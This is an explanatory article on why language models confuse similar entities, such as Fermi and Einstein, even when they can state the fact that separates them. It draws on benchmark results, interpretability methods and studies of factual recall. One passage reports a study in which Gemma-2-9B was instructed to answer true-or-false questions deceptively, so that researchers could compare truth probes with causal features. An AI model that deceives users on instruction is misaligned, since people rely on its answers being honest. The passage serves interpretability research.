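# When a Language Model Stores the Distinguishing Fact but Still Confuses Two Entities

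## What does it mean for a model to hold a fact and still output a confusion?

A large language model is a program that continues text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Such models sometimes confuse similar people, places or concepts, often because they never learned the facts that distinguish them. But a model can also state the fact that distinguishes two people when asked directly, and still confuse them when answering a question that depends on that fact.

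*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A prompt asks the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Einstein formulated that theory, so the answer has to be Fermi. A model may still answer Einstein, even if it correctly names him when asked who formulated special relativity.

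The example is an illustration, and Hu and colleagues don't report any particular model failing on it. The questions in their test suite, TrapQA, have the same structure. In one, the model must choose whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers also ask, in separate conversations, whether each man received the prize. The models they tested picked the wrong scientist on 2.5% to 37% of such questions, often while answering both separate questions correctly.

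A *conflation* is an output that gives one entity an attribute of another, or names one entity in place of the other. The *distinguishing fact* is the fact that rules out one of the two candidates, in this example that Einstein formulated special relativity. A *check question* is a separate question that tests whether the model can state that fact.

People make a closely related mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, recount that participants in the original study fell for such questions 52.3% of the time, even after a warning that some questions might be distorted. The effect vanished when Nixon replaced Moses, because the wrong name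 has to resemble the right one.

Speckmann and Unkelbach then ran four experiments of their own with 914 people, who could reject any question as unanswerable. In the second experiment, participants afterwards answered open questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark, and got 73% of them right. Leaving out everything a participant did not know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%. Money helped a little in the third experiment, where participants who could earn up to €12 gave about 8 illusory answers out of 20, compared with 9.6 for those with nothing at stake.

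The usual explanation is partial matching. According to Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, people compare the words of a question with memory only until the match is good enough. Moses can pass for Noah because both are biblical figures, while Nixon is too different. They also describe earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit in which participants studied the relevant facts just before the test. Afterwards they knew more answers and responded faster, but they noticed no more of the distortions.

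In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) apply the psychologists' phrase "semantic illusion" to language models, using it for a confident wrong answer that some rewording of the question would correct. The parallel is useful but limited. The Moses question contains a mistake and should be rejected, whereas the Fermi question is sound and states its constraint openly. Partial matching is also a theory of human memory, and similar mistakes would not show that a language model makes them in a similar way.

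### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*.

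Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. A head at one position assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then copies in a weighted mix of their information. The second part is the *MLP sublayer* (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a memory with keys and values, in which one set of weights detects patterns in the vector and a second set adds the associated content.

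Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the running total at a token position is the *residual stream*. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The vector x″ goes on to the next layer.

Each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. TrapQA prompts list the two names before the description, so in the Fermi example the vectors at "Fermi" and "Einstein" contain no information about the words "did not formulate". The model can compare the candidates with the constraint only from the description onward, and must do so by the last position, where the answer begins.

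The model converts the final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, while in other settings it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. For example, if "Albert" had a logit of 15 and "Enrico" had 14, "Albert" would be about 2.7 times as probable, because the softmax makes a one-point lead worth a factor of *e*. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

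Because every component adds to the residual stream, each logit is also a sum with one term per attention head and MLP sublayer, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Some components can push towards Fermi while the total still favours Einstein, so much of the processing can be correct even when the answer is wrong. Each run also uses only the trained weights and the text in its context. If the model answers a check question by correctly naming the author of special relativity, that answer doesn't carry over to the Fermi prompt in another conversation, where the model has to retrieve the fact again.

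### Tools for looking inside

The vectors inside a running model are called its *activations*. Research on conflation repeatedly uses three techniques for studying them and one way of scoring detectors.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from activations. They collect activations h from many labelled prompts and fit weights w and a bias b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability of the property, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses this form to estimate the probability of a hazard. Since a probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label, some researchers also train it on random labels as a control, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

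*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run to see what changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves an activation, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to determine the city. For the Fermi prompt, the second run could use the wording "did indeed formulate", and the natural measure would be the difference between the two names' logits, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends.

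*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs to shift its output. Researchers commonly compute this vector as the difference between average activations under two contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains. A multiplier sets the strength of the intervention.

*AUROC* measures how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hu and colleagues tested three detectors that read internal activations on one model's TrapQA answers, and the best scored 0.657, only slightly better than guessing.

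### Three senses of "stored"

To say that a model has a fact stored can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test.

A fact is *elicitable* if the model states it correctly under at least one prompt that does not already contain it. TrapQA tests for this with a pair of yes-or-no check questions that have opposite answers, so a model that says yes to everything gets one wrong. A model that guessed at random would still get both right a quarter of the time, so a pass on any single item is decent but not conclusive evidence. Kim and colleagues instead reword the original question, up to 30 times, to see whether any version draws the right answer. Further rewordings might succeed where those failed, so a failure to elicit a fact is always relative to the prompts tried. Both methods measure only behaviour, and Hu and colleagues state that theirs does not reveal what happens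 inside the model.

A fact is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations. In the Fermi case, a researcher might train a probe on many descriptions that exclude one of two candidates, then test whether it reads "Einstein excluded" at the last position of the prompt. The probe may find nothing there even though the fact is elicitable, because the same weights produce different activations for different prompts. A direct question about special relativity may trigger retrieval of Einstein's authorship when the Fermi prompt does not.

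In the third and most demanding sense, a fact is *causally used* if altering its internal representation changes the output. One older method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* credits to Elazar and colleagues, uses a probe to find a feature's direction, removes that direction from the activations and measures the effect on the model's performance. Another method is patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting activations from a good run into a bad one shows which of them are enough to restore the right behaviour, while the opposite swap shows which ones break it. If the probe detects "Einstein excluded" in the Fermi prompt but removing that direction leaves the logits unchanged, the information was present but the answer did not depend on it.

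A model can encode information that its output does not seem to depend on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task where the correct computation is fully known. On the harder versions of the task, probes could predict how deeply nested each position was with a correlation of about 0.67, yet removing the information they had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket back to the opening bracket it had to match, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. However, further interventions suggested that the attention heads use the same depth information to determine where to attend, so whether the information appears unused may depend on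 the kind of intervention. These networks also have only two layers, far fewer than the models people talk to.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of the gap in a full-sized model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of component features. Only about 12% of the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe had a smaller effect, flipping 6%. On held-out statements, the difference was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%.

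Their experiment also shows that information can causally affect a model's output without making it more accurate. In one analysis, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and overall accuracy did not improve.

A model can use the distinguishing fact and still rank the wrong name first, because the fact may add too little to the right name's logit. In the made-up example, the logits were 15 for "Albert" and 14 for "Enrico". If the representation of "Einstein excluded" contributes 3 of the 14 points for "Enrico", removing it would lower "Enrico" to 11 and make "Albert" about 55 times as probable as "Enrico", up from 2.7 times.

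### Invention and learned falsehoods

Two other kinds of error can look just like a conflation to the reader. One is invention, in which the model has no fact to misapply. For example, when asked for the birthplace of a physicist who rarely appears in the training text, the model confidently names a town. Kim and colleagues call a confident error that no rewording corrects a *confabulation*, and they suspect that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't access it. Hu and colleagues exclude such fabrication from the scope of TrapQA.

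The other is the repetition of a falsehood that the model learned in training. Many people believe that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, but he won it chiefly for his work on the photoelectric effect. A model that learned the popular version may retrieve it accurately and apply it consistently, in which case the error comes from the training data. Hu and colleagues list noisy, outdated and contradictory training data as a separate source of error. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, tests specifically for falsehoods that models pick up from human writing.

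Check questions separate these cases reasonably well. A model has no reliable answer when it is inventing one, but tends to repeat the same wrong answer when it has learned a falsehood. The rewording test would class both errors as confabulations, because no phrasing produces the correct answer. Conflation can also come from ignorance. A model that never learned who formulated special relativity might pick Einstein because he is a physicist, and supplying the missing fact could fix the error. The harder cases are those in which the model answers the check questions correctly and still picks Einstein.

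## How often do models confuse entities whose distinguishing facts they can state?

The most direct count comes from Scientist QA, the larger of TrapQA's two parts. Hu and colleagues began with 9,090 scientists who have their own Wikipedia pages, and gave each one a profile listing occupations, fields, awards, education and notable work. They removed the names and converted the rest with an embedding model, a program that gives similar texts similar vectors. Then they scored how alike the profiles in each pair were:

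score(A, B) = cos(A, B) × m / (m + 7)

Here cos(A, B) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, m is the number of attribute fields in the shorter profile, and 7 is the median across all scientists. The second factor lowers the score of pairs that look alike only because their profiles contain little to tell them apart. The researchers kept the 2,958 highest-scoring pairs.

For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography that broadly fits both scientists, followed by a *decisive constraint*, a statement that rules out exactly one of them. In the item about Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, the constraint is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. ChatGPT then screened out malformed or unverifiable questions, and 2,925 remained after a final proofreading.

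Each question has two versions. The names-only version gives just the two names, in random order, so the model must recall everything else about them. The other version supplies both full profiles. Of the two check questions, the one about Einstein's Nobel Prize tests whether the model gets the distinguishing fact right, and the one about Witten's tests whether it correctly identifies that the right candidate fits the constraint.

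### Error rates

Hu and colleagues tested four models with web search and other tools switched off. The GPT-5.2 version dates from December 11, 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 are of about the same age. Each ran at two levels of *thinking*, the intermediate text that a model can generate before its answer. These are the names-only results:

| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist | Both check questions right | Wrong scientist among those | Share of all errors |
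|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
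| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Claude at low thinking chose the wrong scientist on 699 of the 2,925 questions (23.90%). It answered both check questions correctly on 2,233 items (76.34%), but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of those (18.99%). So it had stated both relevant facts correctly for 60.66% of the questions it got wrong.

That last share ranges from 36% to 80% across the eight settings, but it is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. Gemini has the highest share because it rarely fails a check question, so few of its errors can be attributed to ignorance. Errors where the model answered both check questions correctly range from 1.9% of all questions for Gemini at low thinking to 20.5% for DeepSeek without thinking. For Claude at low thinking, the figure is 14.5%.

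When the prompt included both profiles, errors almost disappeared. The error rate in the worst setting, DeepSeek without thinking, fell to 3.38%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. Claude at low thinking went from 699 errors to 5. The models can evidently apply the constraint when the prompt contains the facts. But the profiles also make the task easier because a model can find the answer by matching phrases. For example, "Nobel Prize in Physics" appears word for word in Einstein's profile but not in Witten's.

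Thinking had mixed effects. It cut Claude's errors by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by just over 70%. Thinking may help because a model can write the distinguishing fact into its context, where later steps can use it much as they would use a supplied profile. But GPT-5.2 improved by only 1.5 percentage points, and Gemini's errors rose from 73 to 92, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

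Hu and colleagues also wrote 1,500 questions of the same kind about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 got 7.2% of the questions about athletes wrong, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings. It passed both check questions 85% of the time in each group, so its higher error rate on buildings doesn't seem to come from knowing less about them.

### Guessing, forced choice and the question writer

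Some of these passes on the check questions must be luck, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of how many. The question about the excluded scientist matters most, because that fact alone settles the choice. Claude at low thinking failed that question while passing the other one on 489 items. If those failures were all guesses at even odds, it would also have passed by luck on about 489 other items. If it chose the wrong scientist on those 42% of the time, as it did on the failures, luck would account for about 204 of the 424 errors, leaving roughly 220, still 31% of all its errors.

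The real effect of luck is probably smaller. When Claude got only one check question right, it had usually answered "no" to both, and a model that answers "no" when unsure will fail the question about the excluded scientist, not pass it by luck. For Gemini, the same calculation removes only 11 of 57 errors at low thinking and 16 of 74 at high thinking. Guessing could therefore account for much of the effect at the weaker settings, but not all of it.

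Forced choice is harder to correct for. The model has to name one of the two scientists, so a model that can't tell them apart will be wrong half the time, when it might otherwise have said it was unsure. Claude at low thinking reported an average confidence of 62 out of 100 for its wrong answers and 72 for its right ones, so it might well have declined to give some of the wrong ones. DeepSeek without thinking reported an average of 85 for both, which suggests that an option to abstain would have helped it less. The format can also hide errors, because it always offers the right name and prevents the model from naming a third scientist.

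The pairs are also unusually similar. Hu and colleagues chose them for their similarity from more than 40 million possible pairs, and describe the test as a diagnostic tool, not a measure of how common such errors are in practice. Claude's 24% error rate on these questions may therefore not match how often it confuses the scientists people ask it about.

Gemini wrote the questions and then made the fewest errors on them. It may have chosen facts that it could recall easily, or phrased the descriptions in ways that suited it. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against ranking Gemini against the other models, and base their argument on all four model families having made the error. ChatGPT's screening could have favoured GPT-5.2 in a similar way, although probably less. Both problems matter much less when comparing the same model at two levels of thinking.

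Models got the same ten questions wrong in all eight settings. One question asks the model to choose between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold based on an award, and another between the economists Robert Aumann and Gérard Debreu based on education. Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to associations that the models share. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, because an award missing from a profile is weak evidence that the scientist never won it. The check questions partly guard against this, because a model that knew the truth would also contradict the faulty key on a check question, and its error would not count as one made with both facts right.

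### Facts that appear under some prompts and not others

Scientist QA covers one narrow kind of question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured more generally how often a model fails to produce a fact that it can produce under better conditions. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models, from Google's small Gemma 3 models to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every question eight times, with and without thinking.

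Each fact links two things in the order in which the source text mentions them, for example the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. A *direct question* asks for the second (where did Oasis first play?) and a *reverse question* asks for the first (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The grade of a question is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

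g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. In the first, the model continues the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In the second, it answers a question at the end of the same passage. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking turned off, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. Encoding in this sense means that the fact can be elicited from the model's output, whether or not it can be decoded from the activations. A model *knows* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse.

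The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds on all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the ordinary questions were no harder. Real successes are not independent, because some facts are easy under every wording, so the definitions contribute less to the real gap than this example suggests.

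Other results are harder to attribute to the definitions. For Gemini 3 Pro, obscurity reduced recall of encoded facts much more than it reduced encoding. The model encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

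The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when the right answer appeared among four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. So a model may be unable to produce "Oasis" from "the Boardwalk" and yet pick it out of a list. Errors on Scientist QA are more surprising because it also shows the model the right name, so failing to produce the name can't be the cause.

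Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Models trained to think used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, since the questions need no chain of reasoning. This is reasonable, but a model that fails both encoding tasks for a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer the answer.

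WikiProfile and the rewording test by Kim and colleagues both count every wrong answer, whether or not the model has mixed up two entities. Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from two trivia and factual benchmarks. Of the models' initial errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations that no change of wording, instruction or sampling setting corrected, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty.

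The 62% is a generous count of what the models know, because one correct answer among 30 rewordings is enough to label a question a semantic illusion. A model with a 5% chance of answering each rewording correctly would get at least one right 79% of the time, assuming independent tries. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Kim and colleagues did check that the rewordings gave away no extra information about the answer, so the successes don't come from hints.

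When an added instruction invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, while semantic illusions went from 62% to 64%. Under the labelling rules, an extra instruction cannot lower the share of semantic illusions, because a question remains a semantic illusion as long as any prompt draws the right answer, however often the model abstains on the others. The experiment therefore can't show how many Scientist QA errors would remain if the models could decline to answer.

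### One name with two meanings

Two entities can also share a name. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Boeing, that can refer to either a company or something else. The models are now old: Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

They first confirmed that every model could describe both meanings when the prompt named the type, as in "fruit Apple". To find out which meaning a model favoured, they asked it to group a list of names by a shared trait. Then they asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as Apple's founding year or Boeing's date of birth. They graded whether the model answered about the right kind of thing, not whether the date was correct.

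The models chose the right meaning 85.3% of the time overall. When the prompt did not name the type, they scored 85.4% if the question called for their favoured meaning and 74.5% if it called for the other one. Naming the type raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. When one such prompt asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation. With only 49 names, each one accounts for 2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the models did better on their favoured meaning in every comparison except one, where Llama 3 did slightly better on the other meaning when the prompt named the type.

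Sedova and colleagues then turned each model's answers into yes-or-no questions and asked the same model those questions. No model confirmed all of its earlier answers. GPT-3.5 answered no when asked whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then wrote that he was "actually born on December 5, 1901".

Scientist QA's check questions are also yes-or-no questions, so a model can fail one even though it can state the fact, as with the Disney answer. Some of the errors that Hu and colleagues leave out of the "both right" group may therefore belong in it, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction from lucky guesses. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the size of this effect in newer models is unclear.

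### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters which of two entities ranks higher or lower on some measure, for instance whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The ten measures included the height of buildings, the population of cities and the spiciness of peppers. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, which used six wordings with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, the models gave the value for each entity, such as a river's length.

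The models would have been right substantially more often if they had compared the numbers they gave for each entity. Larger models were better at comparing entities, but they didn't always give more accurate numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than much larger models, yet were worse at comparing entities.

Three superficial cues swayed the models' choices: the order of the names, the popularity of each entity, and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest". These cues often point to the right answer. For example, people talk about Everest because it is so high. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. For each cue, they computed a risk ratio, which is the accuracy when the cue pointed to the right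 answer divided by the accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one.

Of the three cues, order had the largest effect. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct entity was in the position the model preferred (a ratio of almost 2). The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The models' own numbers mattered more as size increased, with a ratio of around 1.5 for the largest model. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based only on the three cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did.

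The larger models also tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart or when they gave similar values each time, and to use the cues when the numbers were unreliable. That can be a sensible strategy. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern.

Letting the Qwen3 models think raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points and agreement with their own numbers by about as much, but many contradictions remained. In a sample of the reasoning, the models often chose an answer and then produced numbers to justify it. These numbers sometimes differed from the ones the models gave when asked directly. Some apparent contradictions may therefore come from unstable numbers rather than from a failure to use a stable one.

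The order effect could also explain some errors on Scientist QA. Hu and colleagues randomized the order of the two names across questions, so a preference for the first or second name wouldn't favour the right answers overall, but they showed each question in only one order. If a model picked the second name when uncertain, some of its errors would disappear when the names were swapped, and those errors would have little to do with the scientists themselves. Frontier models may be less prone to this than a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Running every question in both orders would show how many errors depend on name order.

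### Later results on a related task

More thinking alone sharply reduced error rates on Scientist QA for two of the four models, so the figures for late-2025 models may not hold for their successors. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026) suggests that the underlying problem persists, although it studies a different task. It tests fast models that choose an AI agent's next action by applying a set of rules to a record of what has happened so far. The models also answer check questions about the facts that determine the right action.

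One of these models, Vega-27B, answered 99.9% of the questions about the facts correctly but chose the right action only 69.1% of the time when given the full record. It chose correctly 91.8% of the time when given only the relevant facts, but accuracy fell to 52.0% when the researchers added irrelevant ones. In 216 of its 371 errors, it acted on a true fact that had no bearing on the rules. Another model, SimpleJev-27B, made no mistakes when given only the relevant facts but was right only 55.1% of the time when given the full record. Not all the models tested had gaps this large. The facts were in the prompt, so the models didn't need to recall them from training.

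## How does a model retrieve what it learned about an entity in training?

When a prompt gives only the names Fermi and Einstein, the model has to retrieve everything else about the two men from its weights. This is called *factual recall*. Researchers usually study it by having a model complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here the entity, "Beats Music", is the *subject*, "is owned by" is the *relation*, and "Apple" is the *attribute* the model should supply. The best-known accounts of how models do this date from 2023 and are based mainly on models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. Later work has confirmed some parts of these accounts in somewhat larger models and revised other parts.

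### From name to attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They gave each model about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, and concluded that recall takes three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues call this *enrichment*.
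2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position use that information to extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

To study enrichment, they converted the subject's vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it had already reached the last layer. For "Iron Man", the 50 highest-scoring tokens in a late layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It fell by about 88% when they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP sublayers to zero, and by less than 30% when they did this to attention sublayers instead.

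Words from Wikipedia paragraphs are only a rough substitute for facts, and reading a vector this way is imprecise, especially in early layers. The lists also contain associations that don't belong to the subject. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the second step, they used *attention knockout*, which stops one position from attending to another across several neighbouring layers. Stopping the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, peaking in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject does.

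The evidence for extraction comes from what each attention sublayer adds at the final position. For GPT-2, at least one of these additions, taken alone, ranked the model's answer first among all tokens in 68.2% of sentences, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the top item from that vector.

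Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They patched in the subject's vectors from early layers, so that later attention received a less enriched version. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, while patching early vectors into the other positions had a weaker effect. Extraction by the later heads evidently depends on what the early layers add to the subject's vectors.

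They used only sentences that the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall. The model can also produce a false answer through the same process when that answer is based on a real association with the subject.

### Adding up support for each answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at how the answer gets the highest logit at the final position. They tested the model Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because each logit is a sum of contributions, they could calculate how much each attention head added to each possible answer's logit, and how much of that came from the subject or from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution.

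*Subject heads* read mostly from the subject and raise the logits of its attributes, even ones irrelevant to the prompt. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads substantially raises the logit of "basketball". *Relation heads* read mostly from the relation and raise the logits of a whole category of answers, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject. *Mixed heads* read from both and favour the correct attribute. The MLP sublayers at the final position also raise the whole category without favouring the correct member.

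None of these has to identify the answer alone. Italy gets support both as something associated with the Colosseum and as a country, so its total is the highest in the entire vocabulary. Answers that fit only one of the two still score well. Albania, which is a country, ranked second, and Rome, which is associated with the Colosseum, ranked third.

Two of their prompts show how similar the rankings for similar entities can be. For the university where Alan Turing was a professor, the three highest-ranked universities were Manchester, Cambridge and Edinburgh. For Stephen Hawking, the same three ranked highest, but in the order Cambridge, Edinburgh and Manchester.

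A toy example shows how such a sum could produce a conflation. Suppose a model has to complete "Australia has the capital city of". Canberra and Sydney are both Australian cities, and the distinguishing fact is that Canberra is the capital. The logit contributions below are invented:

| Source of contribution | Canberra | Sydney | Paris | kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
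| Relation heads | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP sublayers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 8 | 6 |

Paris is a capital but has little to do with Australia, and "kangaroo" is associated with Australia but isn't a capital. Canberra and Sydney get support from every source. The relation heads and mixed heads each favor Canberra by one point because it is a capital. But the subject heads favor Sydney by three points, which puts it one point ahead overall. They favor Sydney because it has a stronger association with Australia, perhaps from appearing more often in the training text.

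As in the made-up Fermi example, the distinguishing fact raises the right answer's score, but not enough for it to win. If the subject heads had added 4 points to Sydney's score instead of 6, Canberra would have won 14 to 13.

The model could still correctly answer a check question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The competing answers to that question are "yes" and "no", so the points that the subject heads add to "Sydney" don't count directly against the right answer.

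This is an extrapolation from the results of Chughtai and colleagues. They kept only prompts for which the correct attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually first. They did not trace any conflations or establish how much each kind of contribution matters. Their classification of heads is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, they counted a head as a subject head if it drew more than ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, although preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

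The account also suggests why recall often works better in one direction. Training on "A is B" can strengthen a path that starts at A and produces B, without creating one that starts at B. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this as indirect. The explanation fits the lower scores on reverse questions that Calderon and colleagues measured in GPT-5.

### How separate are the entities themselves?

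The toy example assumes the model has identified the subject correctly. If the vectors for two entities overlap, later heads could retrieve one entity's attributes for the other.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used about 160,000 sentences mentioning roughly 7,800 entities, and took the vector at the last token of each mention. Because a model can't see the words that follow a name, they gave it each sentence twice and took the vector from the name's second appearance.

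They then checked whether mentions of the same entity formed their own cluster. *Purity* is the share of vectors in a cluster that belong to the right entity, and *inverse purity* is the share of that entity's vectors that the cluster contains. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose Joe Biden has 10 mentions, and the cluster around their average contains 9 of them plus 3 mentions of other people. Purity is 75%, inverse purity is 90%, and F1 is 0.82. An F1 of 1 would mean perfect separation.

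In one test, Sakata and colleagues used names that can refer to several entities, such as "Georgia". They plotted F1 against how ambiguous the name was and scored each model by the area under that curve, which differs from the AUROC used for detectors. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by layer 8.

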